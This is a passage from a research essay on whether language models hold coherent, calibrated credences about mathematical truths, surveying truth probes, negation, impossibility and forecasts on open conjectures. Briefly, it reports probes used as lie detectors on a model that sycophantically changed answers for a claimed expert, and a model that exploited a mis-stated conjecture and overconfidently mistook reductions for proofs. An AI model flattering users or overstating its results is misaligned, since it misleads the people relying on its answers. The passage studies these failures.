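Newer studies of models' internal activity only partly support the diagnosis. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B build a representation of the negated concept. Attention heads in later layers can then override it by promoting words that usually go with the concept when it isn't negated. Disabling attention in those layers greatly improved accuracy on negated prompts. This suggests that a model can represent negation well enough and still give the wrong answer.

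Yoon and colleagues attribute more of the failures to the correction itself, which can be too weak or favour the wrong alternative. Their results fit Asher and Bhar's claim that networks don't apply negation as a fixed operation on a probability, because such an operation would not fail more often as confidence increased. But neither study rules out that training could produce such an operation.

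It is harder to explain the two readouts of Qwen by a faulty representation alone. They came from the same network and the same questions about labels, yet their errors tended to go in opposite directions, so some of the error must arise when the network turns its internal state into an answer. Probes, which read that state directly, also have difficulty with negated sentences. A useful experiment would be to disable the late attention heads and check whether the yes/no probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to something closer to 1.

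## What probes of internal activations show

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a sentence, such as whether it is true, from a model's internal activations. A probe doesn't depend on the model's answer, so researchers can look for a signal of truth even in a model that answers "no" to almost everything. They have found signals that separate true statements from false ones for simple facts and easy sums, but there is little evidence that models also separate necessary truths from contingent ones.

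### How to train a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per token in each. Researchers often use the activations of the last token in a sentence, such as the full stop, because the network can combine information from the whole sentence there.

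For *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Angelos Poulis, Mark Crovella and Evimaria Terzi ran labelled true and false statements through a model and trained a separate probe for each layer. If h is the list of activations for a statement and μ is the average list over the training statements, the probe's output is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The probe multiplies each number in h − μ by the matching weight in w and adds the results. The function σ then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the output is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The trained weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

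Suppose a model has only two activations and w = (2, −1). A statement with h − μ = (1, 0.5) has a total of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the output is 0.82. A statement with h − μ = (−0.5, 1) has a total of −2 and an output of 0.12.

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit the labels of about 1,100 training statements even if the activations are unrelated to truth, so researchers test it on new statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tried four kinds of probe on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. On statements about animals, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 for the random copy and 1.0 for the trained model. The signal therefore comes from the model's training and not from the probe alone.

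In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues found truth directions without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of opposite statements. If the probe's outputs for a pair are p and q, the method looks for weights that minimize the average of

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term penalizes a probe when its outputs for a statement and its negation don't sum to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 get a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 get 0.25. Since the method trains the probe to make these outputs sum to 1, finding that they do is not evidence that the model is coherent. The formula also doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood, or from any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has.

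### Negation and the choice of layer

Early probes trained on ordinary sentences often failed on negated ones. Bao and colleagues suspected that the models were the cause. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as "The salmon is a fish", and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on no topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model.

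More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently under negation, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also used only one layer per model, and the choice of layer can reverse the result.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onwards, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning that the probes consistently ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

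One explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and the country match. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both contain a matching pair, which makes the first sentence true and the second false. A probe that detected matching pairs would classify every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

The measurements fit this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for more. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the failures on two topics might have disappeared a few layers later.

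### A probe that ignores "and" and "or"

Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on simple statements worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". With Llama 3.1 8B, all four kinds of probe succeeded on both, although they did better with "and" on three of the six topics. Bao and colleagues suggest that the model has to interpret the "and" or "or" and combine the truth values of the parts. But a probe could pass both tests by adding up how true the parts are, even if the model hadn't combined their truth values.

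| Parts | Sum | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | True | True |
| One true, one false | 1 | False | True |
| Both false | 0 | False | False |

If each true part of a two-part statement counts as 1 and each false part as 0, true "and" statements have a sum of 2, and false ones have a sum of 0 or 1. True "or" statements have a sum of 1 or 2, and false ones have a sum of 0. The sum therefore separates true from false statements perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, on any test that contains only one kind of statement, even though it doesn't depend on whether the parts are joined by "and" or "or". A test that mixed the two kinds would reveal this, because when only one part is true, "A and B" and "A or B" have the same sum but only "A or B" is true.

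### Arithmetic takes more layers

Poulis and colleagues found that the signal of truth appeared in much later layers for sums than for statements about cities. At layer 12, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an AUROC of only about 0.65, but by layer 25 it did well. This makes sense if the model can look up where Paris is within a few layers but needs many more to add two numbers and compare the result with the proposed answer.

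The probes also did worse on sums with more operations. Even at layer 25, the probe trained on one-operation sums did much worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three. Training on harder sums didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on two-operation sums had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation sums. When the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, a probe trained and tested on three-operation sums had an AUROC of only 0.59, not far above chance.

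The number of steps a statement requires seems to matter more than whether it is necessary, so the late appearance of arithmetic does not show that the model handles necessary truths separately. Poulis and colleagues found much the same pattern for contingent statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes were almost perfect when the list had two cities, but the AUROC fell to about 0.8 with five, and most of the drop came between two and three. With two cities, the model may be able to check both without counting.

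The harder statements were longer, so length may explain some of the decline. Poulis and colleagues also didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so their results don't show whether the models could evaluate the harder statements. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) in a single pass through its layers, there may be no truth signal for a probe to find.

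The probe trained on one-operation sums also worked on statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. Much of what separates right sums from wrong ones in Llama's activations therefore also separates true statements about cities from false ones.

### Five kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes a wider comparison using five kinds of statement, with about 1,200 examples of each of four kinds and 4,000 of the fifth.

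| Kind | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

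In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of that kind and also worked well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

The same probes mostly failed on two tests of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model had changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

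Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general truth directions, which work for many kinds of statement, and specialized ones. To find the specialized ones, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. Each new probe still worked on the kind of statement it was trained on but was close to chance on most others. The strongest general direction was least accurate on logical statements, at 85%.

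The definitional and logical statements are mostly necessary truths and falsehoods, while the empirical ones are mostly contingent. A direction that separates true from false equally well in both groups can't be what distinguishes necessary statements from contingent ones. The specialized logical direction separates logical truths from logical falsehoods, so it doesn't mark necessity either. It could work even if the model represented "99 < 100" as something that just happens to be true.

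We could instead train a probe to separate logical truths from empirical ones, but it would probably succeed by detecting superficial differences, such as logical statements containing more numbers and more sentences with "if". *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports this problem in probes that separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100% accuracy at layer 32. A statistical test ruled out chance, but differences in task format explained all of the accuracy, and the model did not reason differently in the three cases.

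### Falsehood and impossibility

A model could represent a truth as necessary by representing its negation as impossible, not just false. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of impossibility in *Is This Just Fantasy?* using sentences that differed by only a word or two. One set described chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable).

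To find a direction for each contrast, such as improbable versus impossible, the researchers subtracted the activations for one sentence in a pair from those for the other and averaged the differences over many pairs. They then classified a new pair by checking which sentence's activations lay further along that direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the sentences as text, sometimes by a wide margin.

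The probability a language model gives a sentence is a poor guide to whether the event described is possible. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that, under some conditions, every model they tested gave higher probabilities to sentences describing impossible events than to sentences describing merely unlikely ones. One impossible event was a brake giving a car a parking ticket. A model can therefore represent an event as impossible and still give a relatively high probability to the sentence describing it.

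However, "impossible" has a weaker meaning in these experiments than in logic. Lepori and colleagues counted an event as impossible if it broke a law of nature, as baking a cake in a freezer does. Such an event could happen under different laws of nature, but there could be no largest prime number under any laws. They note that a statement's modal category includes whether it must be true, but none of their four categories covers statements that must be.

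In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) came closer to studying logical impossibility, using 17 philosophical cases. These included a square circle, a liar sentence ("This sentence is false") and an object that is both entirely red and not red. Each case had an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control, such as a square drawn inside a circle, making 85 items. The model, Gemma 3 4B, had to label each item coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

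The model gave the expected label only 55.3% of the time. It labeled 58 of the 85 items as paradoxes, including half of the direct contradictions. A probe with the simpler task of separating coherent from incoherent items did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so guessing gives 0.5.

Lee kept all five versions of each case together when dividing the items into training and test sets, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a reworded case. Classifiers that used only the items' length or wording scored between 0.49 and 0.54. These are good controls for such a small sample, but the probe may still have detected only that an item was puzzling. The incoherent group included puzzles that aren't impossible, such as whether a ship remains the same ship after all its planks have been replaced.

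The study also had no group of ordinary falsehoods, so it can't show whether the model represents a contradiction differently from a claim that is merely false.

Researchers could add such a group, train one probe for falsehood and another for impossibility, and test each probe on the other's statements. This would be more informative than measuring the angle between the probes' directions, because two directions can be nearly perpendicular without being separate signals. Ying and colleagues found that the directions for most pairs of their datasets were nearly perpendicular, even when a probe trained on one dataset worked almost perfectly on the other. The model activations varied along fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192. Weights on the remaining dimensions barely affect a probe's output, but they do affect the angle between two probes.

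Statements about square circles are impossible, but they also sound strange, so a probe trained on them could detect the strangeness instead of the impossibility. "674 + 27 − 60 = 639" is just as impossible, but its wording is ordinary. A better test would train a probe to separate statements about square circles and similar impossibilities from ordinary falsehoods, then apply it to wrong sums and equally difficult false statements about cities. If the probe classified the sums as impossible and the statements about cities as merely false, this would be good evidence that the model represents the difference.

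Another test would use the fact that necessary truths stay true whatever else one supposes. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how truth directions change when the prompt includes a relevant passage. In four models, the directions with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

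Their statements concerned contingent matters such as films, politics and company business. Researchers could repeat the experiment with one story in which Paris is in Spain and another in which 8,191 is divisible by 7. A model that treats arithmetic as necessary should represent the first claim as true within its story but the second as false.

### Why a probe's output is not a credence

A probe's output looks like a probability, but its size depends partly on how researchers train the probe. In the example with two activations, doubling both weights raises the first output from 0.82 to 0.95 and lowers the second from 0.12 to 0.02, although the model hasn't changed. The statements stay in the same order, so the AUROC is the same. The size of the weights depends on the training statements, the length of training and any penalty for large weights.

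Even a calibrated probe's output can differ from the model's credence. Suppose a model is completely certain of 100 mathematical claims, of which 95 are true, and its activations are the same for all of them. A calibrated probe would output 0.95 for each claim, the share that are true, although the model's credence in each is 1. Researchers train the probe on truth labels, so it estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the activations.

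The labels also leave it unclear what the probe has learned. Bao and colleagues suggest that truth probes may partly detect what people widely accept, because models learn from human text. Arithmetic helps here, since a model is unlikely to have read that 674 + 27 − 60 = 641. (The philosophical conditions for treating such a signal as a belief go beyond accuracy.)

The truth directions that probes find also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities and "Answer:" after them, the directions became almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. Adding only the question changed them much less. At some layers, probes trained on the bare statements also did much worse on the full prompts. As with the readouts of a model's answers, there is no obvious reason to treat the probe result from any one prompt as the model's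 real confidence.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so researchers also edit the activations to see whether the model's answers change.

Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model along their truth directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Shifts along the specialized directions raised this difference by an average of 0.05, improving the odds of the right answer by about 5%. A shift along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, worsening the odds by about 7%.

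The direction that best detects truth across subjects may therefore not be one the model uses to answer questions. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be a mixture of specialized directions, and that only the specialized directions affect the answers. The effects were small. The questions were also all factual, so a general direction that partly reflected how the model flatters users may have suited them poorly.

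Adarsh and colleagues report a much stronger result, in which shifting activations along their truth directions reliably flipped the model's output. But they calculated each direction by comparing a prompt to support a statement with a prompt to refute it. The direction could therefore encode the instruction, and shifting activations along it would flip the output even if the model did not represent whether the statement was true.

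None of these interventions tested sums or theorems. To show that a model uses a truth signal in arithmetic, researchers would have to shift its activations along a direction found from sums and check whether it began to accept wrong answers such as 639. They would also need to check that it could still give the right sum when asked, because a model that had lost the ability to add would accept wrong answers too.

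## Confidence in mathematical answers and unproved conjectures

A probe or a yes/no question gives a figure for how likely a given statement is to be true. Most research on models' confidence in mathematics measures other things, such as how likely a model's own answer is to be right, or how likely the model is to solve an open problem. These figures differ from credences in mathematical statements, though the two are easily confused. For example, a model can be very confident of solving a problem because it expects to show that the conjecture is false.

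### Truth, correctness and success

Suppose an experimenter asks a model whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, samples one answer, and gets "false". The model could coherently have all three of the following hypothetical probabilities.

| Probability | What it concerns | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes | 0.97 |
| Correctness | The sampled answer, "false", is right | 0.03 |
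| Success | The model will prove or disprove the conjecture today | 0.0001 |

When a model answers a true/false question, the probability it gives that its answer is correct is its credence in the statement if it answered "true", or 1 minus that credence if it answered "false". For other questions, this probability only sets an upper limit on the model's credence in any other answer. If a model is asked for 674 + 27 − 60, answers 639, and gives that answer a probability of 0.3, its credence in the right answer, 641, could be anything up to 0.7.

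The probability that a model will prove or disprove a conjecture depends partly on its tools and budget. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers to prove or disprove in Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them with a limit of $50 per conjecture. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100. The share that a model settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. A good forecast of success should therefore change with the budget, even though the budget has no effect on whether the conjecture is true.

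The probability of success also leaves open which way the model expects the answer to go. Let a be the model's probability of proving a conjecture and b its probability of disproving it, counting only correct proofs. Proving the conjecture entails that it is true, so by No Drop the credence c in the conjecture must satisfy

a ≤ c ≤ 1 − b.

If a = 0.88 and b = 0.02, the credence must lie between 0.88 and 0.98. If a = 0.02 and b = 0.88, it must lie between 0.02 and 0.12. The probability of success is 0.90 in both cases, so that figure alone puts no limit on the credence.

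### Reading confidence from the working

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested ways to estimate whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They used five open models and 2,019 test questions from three sets of word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. The models wrote out their working and then a final number.

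The researchers averaged the token probabilities over either the whole response or only the final number. They also compared the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, which falls more sharply when a single token is improbable. For example, if three tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and a fourth has 0.30, the arithmetic mean is 0.82 and the geometric mean is 0.73.

Two other methods required extra runs of the model. In one, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and compared its probabilities for "True" and "False". In the other, called Monte Carlo dropout, they kept the written response fixed, switched off random parts of the network in each run, and measured how much the probabilities for the final number varied. More variation meant lower confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of the models.

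| | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | Qwen3 8B, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82.4% | 35.0% | 95.8% | 81.0% |
| All tokens, arithmetic mean | 0.053 | 0.457 | 0.006 | 0.144 |
| All tokens, geometric mean | 0.117 | 0.320 | 0.018 | 0.128 |
| Final number, arithmetic mean | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.042 | 0.190 |
| Final number, geometric mean | 0.165 | 0.615 | 0.042 | 0.190 |
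| Probability of "True" | 0.097 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.183 |
| Dropout | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.028 |

For Qwen, confidence measured from the probabilities of the final number's tokens has a calibration error equal to the share of wrong answers, 4.2% on one set and 19.0% on the other. Giving every answer a confidence of 1 would produce the same calibration error. This supports Michael and colleagues' warning against reading confidence from an answer that the preceding working has already determined.

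The arithmetic mean over all tokens in the response had a lower calibration error than either score for the final number in all 15 combinations of model and question set, and the geometric mean had a lower error in 13.

But some of this good calibration looks like luck. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Llama's average score on GSM8K must have been between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard, it was about 0.81 if the score was too high in every confidence band. Llama's accuracy fell by 47 percentage points between the two sets, but its average score fell by seven at most. The score seems to have matched Llama's accuracy on GSM8K mainly because the typical token probability happened to be close to that accuracy.

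Ma and colleagues tested whether the scores also separate right answers from wrong ones by plotting the running average of Llama's token probabilities on GSM8K. The curves started together, then rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. Small differences across the working therefore carry some information about whether the answer is right, but the gap between the two group averages doesn't show how high the AUROC would be.

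Dropout had the lowest calibration error on GSMHard for all five models. But the researchers chose how much of the network to switch off separately for each model and question set, using 100 questions with known answers. In those trials, switching off 10% for Llama on GSM8K gave an error of 0.159, and switching off 20% gave 0.576. So the method succeeded partly because the researchers adjusted its overall confidence to match an accuracy they already knew.

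They also tried correcting the scores afterwards. One method, isotonic regression, uses questions with known answers to convert each score into a probability, and never gives a higher score a lower probability. It reduced Llama's error for the final number on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064. But if nearly every score is close to 1 and 35% of the answers are right, it will give nearly every answer a probability of about 0.35, whether the answer is right or wrong.

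A correction learned from one set of questions can also be wrong for another. When Ma and colleagues applied the correction learned for Llama on GSMHard to GSM8K, the calibration error rose by 0.189. This makes a corrected probability hard to interpret as a credence, because the same response to the same sum could receive a very different probability depending on whether the sum appeared in an easy set or a hard one.

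### Forecasting success on open problems

Word problems have known answers, so a model's confidence on them concerns its reliability on settled questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts for open questions. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They requested 50 obscure conjectures and 50 moderately well-known ones, all of which the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling.

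On 12 August 2026, the model gave each of the 100 conjectures a probability of success, where either a proof or a disproof counted as success. The researchers then had it work on all of them until 1 September, with web search, computing tools and other copies of itself.

A high probability of success on a problem doesn't mean that the conjecture is likely to be true. One conjecture on the list was that a certain weighted measure of boundary area is less than 2 for every convex body, in any number of dimensions. While drawing up the list, the model found that a nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8 has a value of about 2.01. It gave the problem a probability of success of 0.99 because it had already solved it by disproving the conjecture.

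Khaitan and colleagues excluded this problem and seven others that the model or mathematicians had settled before the forecasts. They also excluded two problems that they had stated without a necessary condition, an omission the model had exploited, and three that had no clear true-or-false form. Of the remaining 87, the model settled nine, all with Lean certificates, though some assume geometric results that Lean's library lacks. Other people settled three more after the forecast date, and these count as failures for the model.

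| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The model's average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 successes, but its actual success rate was 0.103. Its expected calibration error was 0.513. According to the researchers, the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. Its only forecast of 0.90 was for a problem that it reduced to a set of inequalities but couldn't prove.

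The Brier score was 0.351. To judge that figure, one can compare it with the score for giving every problem the same forecast f. If a share r of the problems are successes, the score is

r(1 − f)² + (1 − r)f².

With r = 9/87, a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, better than the model's score. A constant forecast of 0.103 scores about 0.093, although nobody could have known that rate in advance. If the model had forecast its average of 0.617 for every problem, it would have scored 0.356. Varying its forecasts between problems therefore improved its score by only about 0.005.

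The forecasts seem more useful for ranking problems. The AUROC was 0.714, so a problem the model settled had a higher forecast than one it didn't settle about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model settled four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75 (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%).

But this ranking depends on nine successes, which were not independent because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled a slightly larger set of 92 problems, keeping related problems together, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also don't specify how much effort the model put into each problem. If it worked harder on problems it thought it could solve, the extra effort could have helped make its forecasts come true.

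### What the 0.5 cut-off does

The list contains only problems with forecasts of at least 0.5, so the average forecast had to be at least 0.5. Since the model settled only 10% of the problems, the average forecast had to exceed the share settled by at least 0.4.

The model is overconfident on these problems, regardless of the cut-off. A calibrated forecaster succeeds on half of the problems to which it gives a probability of 0.5, and discarding its lower forecasts doesn't change this. But the cut-off can make a forecaster look overconfident even if its forecasts are right on average across all problems.

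Suppose a model has a 30% chance of settling each of 300 problems but judges its chances imperfectly. It forecasts a 10% chance for 100 of them, 30% for another 100 and 50% for the rest. Its average forecast is 30%, which matches its success rate. If researchers keep only the problems with a 50% forecast, the model will settle about 30 of those 100. It will appear overconfident by 20 percentage points because the researchers have discarded the low forecasts that offset the high ones.

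The request for 100 problems may have made this worse. If the model could find only 40 problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, it would have had to add 60 others and forecast at least 0.5 for those too. The 42 forecasts between 0.50 and 0.59 fit this explanation but don't establish it. I think the study shows that we shouldn't take this model's forecasts literally when it picks its own problems, but it provides much less evidence about the model's forecasts for problems that someone else picks.

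### How often conjectures turn out to be true

A reasoner with no special insight into a conjecture can start from a base rate, the share of similar conjectures that prove to be true. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about this rate. The researchers randomly selected 200 recent mathematics papers that contained an open conjecture, took one conjecture from each, and had GPT models attempt them in up to three passes. Each later pass used a stronger version of the model on the conjectures that remained unresolved.

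| Pass | Counterexamples | Proofs | Counterexamples as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49 | 33 | 60% |
| Second | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| Third | 6 | 11 | 35% |
| Total | 70 | 55 | 56% |

If all the proposed solutions are correct, 55 of the 200 conjectures are true, 70 are false, and 75 are unresolved, so the share of true conjectures is between 27.5% and 65%. The falling share of counterexamples suggests that false conjectures tend to be easier to settle, so most of the unresolved ones may be true. A second copy of the model that produced each solution accepted 84% of the solutions, but it could make the same mistakes as the first.

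Many of the counterexamples also refute only the literal wording of a conjecture. They include a graph with a single point and the trivial group, which has only one element, and the mathematicians who proposed these conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. A model could reasonably give a low credence to the conjecture as printed and a high credence to the intended claim, so a base rate depends on which version researchers count.

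Counterexamples were much less common in a release that covered better-known problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 of these results, or 21%, as counterexamples.

Famous conjectures have usually survived many attempts to refute them, which would explain much of the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new conjectures are true, and that after 50 years mathematicians have refuted 90% of the false ones and proved 60% of the true ones. Out of 100 conjectures, 20 true ones and 5 false ones are still open, so an open conjecture of that age has an 80% chance of being true. If mathematicians had instead proved 95% of the true ones, only 2.5 true ones would still be open, and the chance would be 33%. A long history without a counterexample therefore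 supports a conjecture only to the extent that a counterexample would have been easier to find than a proof.

The share of counterexamples also differs from the share of false conjectures, because the counts record some refutations as general proofs. A single counterexample refutes "every number of this kind has the property", but refuting "some number of this kind has the property" requires a proof that none of them has it. The counts also leave out problems that nobody has settled, including more than 3,600 of those that OpenAI posed to its model.

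### A widely held belief that was false

The October release also refuted a belief about multiplication. The method taught in schools takes roughly n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, recounts that mathematicians believed for millennia that no method was faster, until a 23-year-old student found one in 1960.

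Later methods reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers to about n log n. For numbers with a million digits, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. David Harvey, who developed the n log n method with Joris van der Hoeven, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that before October the method was "widely believed to be optimal". He adds that most of the other results in the release "were at least supposed to be true".

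OpenAI's model found a method that needs only about n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². In theory, the speedup, a factor of (log n)^ε, grows without limit as n increases. But for numbers with up to 10¹⁰⁰ digits, this factor differs from 1 by less than one part in 10⁵⁴, so timing multiplication programs could not have revealed that the belief was false. As with Gauss's estimate for the number of primes, the evidence from feasible calculations had almost no bearing on the general claim.

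The model also found a way to compute the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into frequencies, in slightly fewer than n log n steps. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use this method in practice soon. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that in November OpenAI proved the transform needs only about n times the square root of log n steps in the standard theoretical model.

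The same November release also refuted a belief that was too optimistic. Many researchers had conjectured that a computer could multiply two n × n tables of numbers, called matrices, in about n² steps, almost as fast as it could write down their entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof that it takes about n^2.25 steps. Simply expecting faster algorithms would not have prevented both mistakes, because researchers had been too pessimistic about multiplying numbers and too optimistic about multiplying matrices.

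Despite these reversals, it may still have been reasonable to be confident, since someone who is 95% sure of each of 20 conjectures should expect to be wrong about one. But a credence of 1 would have been a mistake, even though the probability axioms require it for whichever claims are true. The reversals also show the danger of judging a model by its agreement with experts. In September 2026, a model that gave a probability of 0.95 to the claim that n log n was optimal would have matched expert opinion and been wrong, and a benchmark that used expert opinion as its answer key would have rewarded it.

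In his note, Harvey writes that he found the new bound absurd at first sight, but judged it plausible after two weeks of asking Claude to explain the argument. He adds that a formal proof in Lean would greatly increase his confidence.

### Asking for a credence before the answer is known

None of these studies asked a model how likely an open conjecture was to be true. Khaitan and colleagues asked instead for the probability of success, and Jenne and colleagues had a model score how likely each conjecture was to be solved soon. Those scores averaged 0.34 for conjectures that later received a proposed proof and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, with a large overlap between the groups.

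*FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a set of 50 problems that mostly ask for a mathematical object nobody has found. Adamczewski reports that its makers think 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution, which amounts to an average credence of between 0.6 and 0.9 that the requested objects exist.

The conjectures in *OEIS Open* would suit a test of whether models give consistent probabilities. Their Lean versions are precise, which reduces disputes over wording, although some may not match what the mathematicians meant. Researchers could take models whose training ended before anyone settled the conjectures and ask, in separate conversations, for the probability that each conjecture is true (c) and that it is false. They could also ask for the probabilities of proving it (a) and disproving it (b). Without waiting for any solutions, they could then check whether the probabilities of true and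 false sum to 1 (negation complementarity) and whether a ≤ c ≤ 1 − b.

Calibration is harder to test, because the conjectures that get settled first are not a random sample. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 conjectures, and 70 are true. If counterexamples are easier to find than proofs, mathematicians might refute 20 of the 30 false conjectures in the first year and prove only 20 of the 70 true ones. Half of the 40 settled conjectures would be true, so the model would look overconfident by 0.2 even though it was perfectly calibrated on the full set.

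Researchers could avoid this bias by asking questions that a computer can always settle but that the model does not have time to work out, such as whether a given 60-digit number has an even number of prime factors. They would know every answer and could check whether the model gives probabilities near 0.5, as a logical inductor eventually would if it could find no useful pattern. They could also give the model more time, or some of the factors, and measure how quickly its probabilities move towards 0 or 1.

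## Training experiments on coherence and calibration

Tests of finished models can show that their probabilities conflict or are too high, but they rarely show why. To look for causes, researchers train copies of a model in different ways and compare the results. Their work suggests that training a model to predict text doesn't encourage it to keep the same credence when the context changes, nor does rewarding correct answers encourage it to report its uncertainty accurately.

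### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect next-token predictor can assign different probabilities to the same statement in different contexts. Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. The first always asserts that 8,191 is prime, and the second always denies it. The first writes formally 70% of the time and informally 30%, and the second does the reverse. The correlation between style and author, ρ, is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

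When a question arrives in the formal style, Bayes's rule gives the probability that the text comes from the first author:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7 = (1 + ρ) / 2.

The best predictor therefore gives "8,191 is prime" a probability of 0.7 in the formal style and 0.3 in the informal style. Within each style it is coherent, because it gives the negation the remaining probability. But a trader can sell a ticket on the statement for $0.70 in one style and buy the same ticket for $0.30 in the other. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps $0.40 whether or not 8,191 is prime. (If the two bets must add up to one ticket, the profit is $0.20.)

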